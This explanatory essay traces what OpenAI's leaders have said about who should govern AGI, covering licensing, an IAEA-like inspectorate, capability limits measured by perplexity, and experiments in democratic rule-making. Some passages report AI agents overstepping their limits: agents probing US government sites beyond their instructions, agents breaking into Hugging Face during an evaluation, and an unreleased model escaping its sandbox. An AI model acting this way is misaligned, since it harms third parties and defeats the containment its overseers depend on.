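# What OpenAI's leaders have said about who should govern the path to AGI

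## What there is to govern, and OpenAI's first full statement

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit, on the premise, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, that AI could be the most powerful and potentially dangerous invention in human history. Altman is now its chief executive and Brockman its president; Sutskever has left. Since 2023, while OpenAI has continued to build the most powerful AI, its leaders have said many times that the companies building such AI should not decide alone what happens with it. They have called for government licences, an international inspectorate and democratic choice of the rules AI follows. Their latest proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* of 30 November 2026, is to limit how capable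 AI becomes relative to people.

OpenAI has defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two ways. Its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2023 OpenAI was describing it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The older definition at least suggests a test, since economists can study which jobs machines do better, while the newer one relies more on judgment. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) used "superintelligence" to mean "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI".

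A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This takes compute, meaning computing power and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. "We all need more compute," OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI's Sarah Friar on the investment needed to advance AI*. Regulators are interested in compute because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, and a law can attach duties to every model trained with more than a set amount. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, relies on legal thresholds of this kind.

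### Three questions in one

"Who should govern AGI?" runs together at least three questions, and people who agree on one of them can disagree about the rest.

One question is whether to build more capable systems, and how fast. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. It had just disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it has since resumed. The company itself decided when to stop and set the condition for starting again. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

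How a finished system should behave is a separate question. That same month OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour, and quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Someone has to decide how hard an AI should push when something stands in its way, and when it should give up or ask. In this case, OpenAI's staff decided.

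Governance also includes control of the company itself. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Fortune (2023) explained that the board could do this because its directors didn't answer to shareholders, so even Microsoft, which had billions of dollars in the company, could not tell OpenAI what to do. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounts that Altman was back within days, after hundreds of employees had threatened to quit.

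Who gets to use AI and who profits from it are best treated separately from who governs its development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because heavy use was straining its compute. That decision was about access. A person can have cheap access to a technology, and even a share of the profits, without any say in what its makers build next.

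These distinctions matter because it is easy to mistake a concession on one question for a concession on another. For example, OpenAI could let the public vote on every default setting of ChatGPT and still decide alone how fast to train its successor.

### Two early promises

Altman was talking about outside control long before ChatGPT. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was working out how "wide swaths of the world" could vote for the members of a "new governance board". The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* quotes the same words. *Sam Altman, then and now*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the company, adds Altman's reason, which was that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" In 2024 Marcus was still asking what had become of the plan.

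In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to use whatever influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all. It did not promise to share that influence, and the Charter has no elected board. OpenAI did promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter appointed no outsider to decide when a rival had met these conditions. It also insisted that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. When Altman (2026) listed the principles guiding OpenAI's work in *Our principles*, he included no promise to stop competing. He wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to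 collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers before going further.

### *Planning for AGI and beyond*

OpenAI published its first full statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on 24 February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT. In it, Altman wrote that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential" and made a series of proposals about how the world should handle AGI, some much more definite than others.

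| Proposal | Who would decide | When | Altman's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release stronger systems step by step | OpenAI | Already under way | "we want to deploy them" |
| Share the governance of AGI widely | Nobody specified | No date | "We want" |
| Hold a global conversation on governance, benefits and access | Nobody specified | No date | "we hope for" |
| Independent audits before release | An unnamed auditor | Details "later this year" | "We think it's important" |
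| Independent review before training | An unnamed reviewer | "At some point" | "it may be important" |
| Limit the growth of compute for new models | "the most advanced efforts", by agreement | "At some point" | "it may be important" |
| Give governments insight into large training runs | Governments would be informed; no decision-maker specified | No date | "it's important" |

Altman wrote about OpenAI's own steps as things the company was already doing, but measures that would give others power over OpenAI were mostly things he hoped for or thought might become important. The firmest of these was his proposal for audits before release, but he did not specify who would do the audits or what would happen if a model failed.

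The essay centres on gradual deployment. OpenAI would release a model, watch how people used it, correct what went wrong, and then release a stronger one. Altman claimed that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He added that OpenAI "would significantly change" its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, but left OpenAI to judge whether it had.

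OpenAI endorsed shared governance but said little about how it would work. Altman hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on wide bounds for the use of AI. Three months later, he and his colleagues developed this idea into a call for AI's "bounds and defaults" to be chosen democratically. Altman also wanted "public consultation for major decisions", but consulting people doesn't give them the power to decide. A global conversation doesn't either, unless somebody has agreed in advance to be bound by the result.

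Review before training is potentially a much stronger idea, since it would let an outsider object before the model exists. But Altman gave the reviewer no power to refuse, and he hedged twice about the need for review ("at some point", "may be"). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* expressed the company's belief that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. This is firmer about timing, but a developer can write its own documentation, whereas the 2023 proposal was for independent review.

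The proposed limit on compute applies to its rate of growth. Suppose the largest training run this year uses *C*, and developers agree to at most double that figure each year. After three years the largest run could use 8*C*. If they would otherwise have quadrupled it each year, it would have reached 64*C*. The agreement would delay larger runs without capping their eventual size, and it would not restrict better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. Altman proposed no rate. In 2026 he described OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which he attributed to a belief in universal prosperity. This breaks no promise, since the 2023 sentence set no date beyond "at some point" and data centres serve users as well as training runs, but it does show how little that sentence constrained anybody.

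Altman singled out governments only when he called for insight into training runs. He wanted them to have information about runs "above a certain scale", but did not specify the scale. A government that knows about a training run cannot stop it unless a law gives it that power. OpenAI did not propose official licences or an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency until May 2023.

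A few of the measures in the essay were already in force when Altman wrote it: the Charter's promise to stop competing, a cap on investors' returns, and a nonprofit with power to override the business. These parts have also aged worst. In October 2025, OpenAI added a notice that the essay's description of the company's structure is out of date, as shown in the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

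### Two critics, and the case for learning by release

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared OpenAI's essay to an imagined ExxonMobil statement on climate change. The statement is superb and promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, but the company keeps selling oil in the meantime. In his view, OpenAI likewise neither apologised for its past pace nor planned to slow down now, but promised to get everything right "at some indefinite point" of its own choosing.

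Alexander argued that even if chatbots, unlike oil, are harmless until some later threshold, releasing them leaves researchers less time to make AI controllable. Between early 2022 and early 2023, the forecast for superintelligence on the site Metaculus moved from around 2043 to 2031. If OpenAI's releases helped bring the date forward (and he thought the forecasters had somewhat overreacted), then those researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. He also pointed out that anyone who believed in gradual release would wait for society to adjust to one model before releasing the next. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

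Alexander then gave better arguments for OpenAI than Altman had. A careful developer with a two-year lead might do best to use that time late, when there are dangerous systems to study. Research now might use up the easy gains in algorithms, so that later progress depends on hardware, which grows slowly and visibly. Or a frightening but survivable accident might happen early enough for governments to respond. He doubted all three arguments, because leads in AI had disappeared within months and each argument relied on companies and governments behaving well later, when the temptations would be greater.

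The argument from an early accident has since had something like a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By late September, Condon reported, lawmakers were pressing for a slowdown, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for one, and Trump had agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers. Trump had also ruled out a crackdown. People took the attack as a warning, but it did not produce the concerted response that the argument depends on.

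Alexander wanted OpenAI to keep its promises but make them firmer. He asked who would decide, under the Charter, whether a rival had a better-than-even chance or counted as safety-conscious. He suggested that OpenAI publish specific triggers and say what it would do when each was met. In his analogy, ExxonMobil's promise would start to mean something if it took legal effect at 1.5 degrees of warming.

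Before publishing the essay, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares (2023) set his remarks beside the published text in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. His impression was that Altman had reworded passages to leave room for more points of view but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind. For example, Soares had found the draft's sentence about significantly changing plans too vague to understand. In the published version, Altman specified "our plans around continuous deployment" but still did not explain what would change them.

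Soares also objected to the aim of sharing governance at all in the near term, which Alexander had not challenged. He expected early AGI to be able to overpower the rest of the world, and equal access to it sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He also thought it was a bad idea to try to avert catastrophe by committee. He praised the Charter's promise to stop competing and agreed that nobody should try to control the world behind closed doors, so he was hardly complaining that OpenAI was keeping too much power. If he is right about how sudden AGI will be, wide participation will come too late or do damage, and gradual deployment will not help much either, because experience with weak systems will not carry over to a system that powerful.

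Altman argued from the opposite expectation. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, he wrote, so planning in a vacuum was very difficult, and OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He thought it better to make mistakes while the stakes are low than to face a situation with "one shot to get it right". In 2026 he gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had once worried about releasing, and said the worry had turned out to be misplaced. The example is fair, but it shows experience correcting too much caution, and the critics fear that there will be too little.

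The events of 2026 partly support each side. Alexander's worst case, in which the moment for restraint never arrives, did not happen. OpenAI did pause training, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying this came at "a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Step-by-step release teaches the public much less about a model that escapes before release than about models already released. Of the proposals in the 2023 essay, independent review before training comes closest to addressing that danger, and Altman put it off to "some point".

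## Licences, international inspection and limits on capability

In February 2023 Altman thought independent review might become important "at some point". On 16 May he asked the United States Senate to consider requiring developers to get a licence. He testified alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and his spoken answers were much bolder than his written statement.

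In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) advised the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". A licence can be refused, whereas registration only tells the government what a developer is building. The government could therefore have followed Altman's advice by requiring registration alone, which would have given it no power to stop anyone. He wanted companies to test their models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. He also wanted many kinds of experts and organisations to write and update the safety standards through a "multi-stakeholder" process, but he did not say who would settle their disagreements.

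In his opening remarks, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman spoke of "licensing and testing requirements" but did not mention registration. Under questioning he went further and proposed an agency that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to a summary by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. This was his "number one" recommendation, according to giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape.

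The power to revoke a licence is important because people keep discovering what a model can do after its release. An agency that could only grant or refuse a licence would have to get every decision right the first time.

Altman told the senators that OpenAI already brought in outsiders for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing a system. His written example was more modest. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had made a "preliminary" evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. That evaluation is useful evidence, but it falls far short of an audit by someone with the power to delay a release.

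The other witnesses proposed different approaches. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people was greatest, and no regulation of the technology itself. This works well for software that screens job applicants but badly for a model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a use, which is the kind Altman's threshold was meant to catch. Marcus, who summed up the big companies' preferred plan as "trust us", wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, as in a clinical trial. He also wanted an eventual international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, devoted to AI safety.

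### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published an international version of the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement.

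A joint project would remove most of the pressure to race, but it would give whoever ran it a great deal of power. A yearly cap would leave the companies in place, but somebody would have to measure capability, which is much harder than measuring compute, whose growth Altman had suggested limiting in February. OpenAI did not propose a rate for the cap or a unit of capability. If a model's score on an exam rises from 90 to 99 per cent in a year, its correct answers have increased by a tenth and its errors have fallen by nine tenths. The developer would have broken a cap of 50 per cent a year if capability were measured by errors, but not if it were measured by correct answers.

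The new organisation would be "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency). It would have authority over every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements. Companies would first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

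Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits. OpenAI thought the risks of the systems available in 2023 were in line with those of other internet technologies, so the inspectorate would have had nothing to inspect that year. This is consistent with a proposal about superintelligence, but it also meant that OpenAI was volunteering for rules that did not yet apply to its own products.

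"Governance of superintelligence" argues that stopping development would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail because the benefits are so large, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more and more people are trying. These trends are also a problem for the inspectorate it proposes. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after three years a developer needs only a twenty-seventh as much, and a compute threshold that was right at the start will miss that developer. The best reply is that inspectors need to watch only the few largest projects, and only until safety research catches up, whereas a permanent ban has to catch everyone. That makes inspection more practical than a ban for a while, but it doesn't make inspection a permanent solution.

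### What the IAEA does, and whether AI is similar

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what is in its plants, using seals, cameras and samples. They work with physical quantities, and the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. The agency cannot punish a country, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

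OpenAI was therefore asking for an authority stronger than the IAEA. It would have inspectors, as the IAEA does, but it could also restrict deployment, a power that countries have kept for themselves in nuclear energy.

The nuclear analogy holds best for hardware. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count the chips and meter the power. OpenAI relied on this when it argued that tracking compute and energy could make international inspection workable. But the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to run a model for customers, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. Inventory checks can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place.

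The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have none. An AI inspectorate would instead have to inspect the countries that are ahead in AI. I think this is the weakest point of the comparison with the IAEA, because those countries are also the best able to refuse.

### Two hard cases for a licence

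Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. If such an open-weight model is five months behind the best closed model, and the closed model crosses the licensing threshold in January, the open one crosses it in June. An agency could refuse permission then, but if it revoked the licence after the weights were published, thousands of people would still have copies. An American agency cannot refuse permission to a developer abroad, which is presumably why Altman told the Senate to consider licensing "on a global scale".

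Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would avoid the refusal but defeat the purpose of licensing. The open model would never need a licence, even though by June it could do everything that had worried the agency in January. So national licensing only delays the problem by some months. That time may be valuable for preparing, for example by repairing software that the new models can attack.

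Harm before release is the other hard case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a licence needed only for release would not have covered them. Altman's 2023 wording handles this better because it includes development as well as release. A development licence could require a secure test environment and an outside check on it. But the agency would have to grant the licence before anyone could measure the model's capabilities, so in practice it would have to rely on compute or the developer's forecasts.

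### Who would benefit from licensing?

One objection to Altman's plan is that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules to serve its own interests. If a licence costs $10 million in tests and paperwork, a company spending billions can easily afford it, while a start-up may give up. The established companies also know the most about frontier models, so a multi-stakeholder process will rely on their expertise, and they may persuade the other participants to adopt their existing practices as the standard.

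OpenAI replies that universities, hobbyists and small companies would be exempt because they would work below the threshold. This answers much of the objection, but OpenAI's most serious future competitor is more likely to be a well-funded company about to cross the threshold for the first time. That company would need a licence just as it began to compete.

Drug approval also burdens newcomers, and few people would abolish it for that reason. Licensing should be judged on whether the regulator can set standards that established firms dislike, a question Altman left open. The evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. IBM, also an established firm, argued against regulating the technology. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly as a barrier to competitors, it would probably have kept asking for it.

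### The 2025 testimony

In his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, Altman no longer asked for licences, a new agency or an international inspectorate (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, and said that "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." He was also confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office. By OpenAI's 2023 reasoning, a date that close should have strengthened the case for oversight.

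Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from Altman's earlier appearance, but acknowledged that the hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", had a different focus. The different focus explains much of his written statement, but it explains his answers less well. A senator asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He did accept that there must be "some guardrails", agreed that rules should depend on risk, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

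Altman's best-known answer was that one kind of rule would be "disastrous", but accounts differ on which rule he meant. Lima-Strong describes proposals that developers vet their own systems before release, while giga.law and Wildeford describe a requirement for government approval. The second version is more plausible, since OpenAI already tested its own models and Altman had just boasted of it. It is also more damaging, because requiring government approval before release means requiring a licence.

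Altman may have had only ordinary models in mind in 2025, which would make his two positions consistent, since he had always wanted to exempt those models. If so, he might have been expected to propose something separate for the most powerful ones. Mowshowitz guesses that he was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The mood had changed, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking even voluntary guidance as paternalism.

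### Back to international standards

That November, OpenAI warned of an economic transition that "may be very difficult in some ways" and stressed that empirical safety research should guide global decisions (Rediff, 2025). Its recommendations included shared standards among the leading developers and public oversight in proportion to a system's capabilities, neither of which would require a developer to get permission.

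By September 2026 the government was reviewing OpenAI's models before release, with the company's agreement. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. The review was the closest the company had come to the prior approval that Altman had reportedly called disastrous, but OpenAI did not need a licence to release the model.

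In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself when it needs to, but that it cannot manage alone and that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination. Constantin reports that Altman told the UN Security Council the same month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

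Shared standards are a smaller request than an inspectorate, because each country can apply them in its own way. Even so, Altman was asking for something his own government had resisted. At the Security Council a year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. If the United States refused to join an inspectorate, its inspectors would have no access to OpenAI.

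### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman made their most ambitious proposal since 2023. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", in OpenAI's words, and for developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold. They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they thought every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

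The new proposal is in one respect stricter than the yearly cap of 2023. Developers would have to wait at a threshold until they had the safeguards, whereas a yearly cap lets them advance every year whether or not safety research has kept up. But the 2023 proposal included a new organisation to back the agreement. This time, as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They offered only a rough test for placing the first threshold, which was whether humans can still monitor a model's behaviour.

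The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as human abilities grew. The second condition could be very permissive. Scientists can do more with an AI assistant than without one, and if that counts as growth in human ability, each advance in AI will help justify allowing the next one.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's post a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is close to right if each developer judges its own evidence. But he overstates the problem if someone independent judges the safeguards, because a limit that changes only on good evidence can still hold a developer back for years.

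To measure progress towards the thresholds, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

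Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but sees two problems. One is that developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same overall probability but one divides it into half as many tokens, that model's average in the formula doubles, so its perplexity is the square of the other's (for example, 25 instead of 5). Scoring per character would remove this difference, but differences in training data would still affect the result.

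The other, more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what developers add afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before answering, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of it. Pretraining has improved sharply since then, so the limit would catch more now, but a developer that reached it could still improve its models in other ways.

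A perplexity threshold is also hard to set, because models should reach it before they become dangerous, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR nevertheless called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. A colleague of hers thought it much better than compute alone, because so much progress now comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity seems better suited to deciding which models need closer examination than to serving as the limit itself.

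Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Altman hoped the field would agree on "common limits" and connected the idea to the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026.

### What exists in December 2026

The accord has led to its first deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

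States have gone further than the federal government in making duties compulsory. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will impose the same duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws give outsiders information about frontier developers but do not create a licence that a state could revoke.

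| What OpenAI's leaders asked for in 2023 | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A federal agency that grants and revokes licences | No licensing agency; voluntary government review of some models |
| Independent audits | Outside auditors due by 31 December under the voluntary accord; compulsory annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Safety standards that experts keep up to date | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |
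| Published test results | Compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| An international authority like the IAEA | None |
| A joint government project or a yearly cap on capability growth | Neither; OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds in November 2026 |
| No licences or audits for developers below a capability threshold | No licences for anyone; New York's duties depend on revenue |

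## Democratic choice of the rules AI follows

An agency could license a model and still let its developer decide what the model does for users, such as whether it writes erotica, criticises a politician or gives medical advice. OpenAI's leaders have come closer to promising the public a decision on these rules than on anything else. The company has also run two programmes to consult people about them, so its leaders' statements can be compared with what it did.

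### Bounds and defaults

A default is how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything different, and a bound is a limit that users cannot remove. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. The Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave, contains a rule against abusing the user. This rule is a default, so ChatGPT should generally insult a user who asks for it for fun. The refusal to help make a bomb is a bound, so it applies however the user asks.

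Both terms come from OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published on 16 February 2023, when users were complaining that ChatGPT was politically biased. OpenAI explained that its staff wrote guidelines rather than instructions for every question ChatGPT might face. Human reviewers followed the guidelines when rating sample answers, and the model generalised from the ratings to questions no reviewer had seen. One sentence in the guidelines could therefore affect a huge number of conversations.

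OpenAI planned to improve the defaults, let users customise ChatGPT "up to limits defined by society", and seek public input on both the defaults and the "hard bounds". It wrote that trying to make all these decisions alone would fail the Charter's commitment to avoid an undue concentration of power. But it wanted people to make only "many" of the decisions collectively, and it wrote of giving the public influence over the rules, not control.

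By May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had dropped these qualifications. In their post calling for an international inspectorate, they wrote that people everywhere should "democratically decide" the bounds and defaults for AI systems. They said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

They also left it unclear who would vote. In the same post, they wanted individual countries to decide what an AI may say. Suppose most people in the world want AI to refuse requests to mock religious figures, but most Danes want it to comply. A worldwide vote would then override the Danes. Global and national decisions are compatible if the world sets very wide bounds and each country chooses its own rules within them, but Altman and his colleagues did not say who would decide which questions to settle globally.

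### Ten experiments

Three days after that post, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic rule-making. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome via a transparent decision making process". OpenAI used "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people come to understand each other's views and may change their own. The group could decide by majority vote, through elected representatives or as a randomly chosen jury.

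An opinion poll does not meet this definition because the respondents never talk to each other, and a focus group does not meet it because its members make no decisions.

Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish its code, and report by 20 October, about three months after OpenAI was due to choose the winners. A team that recruited the minimum had $200 per participant for all its expenses, including its own work, so these were small experiments. OpenAI restricted them to questions about model behaviour, such as when an assistant may give legal advice or whom an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO". It chose these questions because it could test a recommendation by comparing a modified model with the original. In February it had also mentioned seeking public input on its deployment policies, which the grants did not cover.

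OpenAI said the results were not binding, "at least for now". Participants could therefore only make recommendations, and no project could fully meet OpenAI's definition, however well its team ran it. OpenAI wrote that the answers mattered less than improving the process, and it asked applicants to guard against "participation washing", or consulting people to look accountable while keeping control of the decision.

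Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Three of the winning teams had quite different ideas of what a public view is.

The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules that opposing groups could all accept. Participants discussed a policy question, AI drafted policy clauses, experts selected among the clauses, and people voted on the resulting policy. Every guideline its American participants produced, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.

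Checking each group's support separately can change which rule wins. In this invented example, 100 people from three groups vote on two rules, and a rule needs two-thirds support.

| Group | Members | In favour of rule A | In favour of rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| Blue | 30 | 24 (80%) | 21 (70%) |
| Green | 20 | 5 (25%) | 14 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 74 (74%) | 70 (70%) |

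If the organisers count everyone together, both rules pass and rule A is more popular. If at least two-thirds of every group must support a rule, rule A fails because too few Greens support it, but rule B passes. The overall count depends on average support across the groups, weighted by their size, while the stricter test depends only on the group that supports the rule least.

The stricter test protects a minority only if the organisers count that minority as a group. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team found a few people who thought it wrong, no matter what, to restrict an assistant from answering certain questions. Their disagreement need not follow party lines, so a guideline can have 72 per cent support in each party and still override all their objections. Every guideline can also easily fail the test, in which case OpenAI still decides how the model behaves.

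*Generative Social Choice* used AI and mathematical theory to produce a short list of statements that represent the range of opinion, rather than a single winner. Roughly, if the list has five statements, any fifth of the participants who agree with each other should find one that represents them. The 20 Greens in the example would be just numerous enough to get one. The list gives a developer an accurate picture of disagreement. This approach works well for defaults, since a company can offer several sets of them, but less well for a bound, where the company has to choose one rule for everyone.

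The Democratic Fine-Tuning team asked participants about values instead of rules. A chatbot discussed a scenario with each participant, then wrote a "value card" describing what that person thought mattered. Participants then reviewed and evaluated the cards. Two people might disagree about whether an assistant should advise a teenager to leave home but agree that it should help her find an adult she can trust. The method's weakness is that it relies on a chatbot's summaries of what people think, although participants could check them.

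Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Because a single vote gives a rule little authority when opinions change this quickly, OpenAI suggested either repeating the process or looking for deeper values that change less. The projects also fell short of being broadly representative. Some teams found that people they had recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behave, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, found that speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

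The deliberation itself went better. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. A clause requiring regular updates to the chosen policy averaged 85 per cent support.

Anthropic, a rival developer, trained an experimental model in 2023 on a constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped to draft.

### The 2025 survey

In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and build it into its models. Later that year it published the first Model Spec, which gave the public a specific text to criticise. By February 2025 the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It published the main results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

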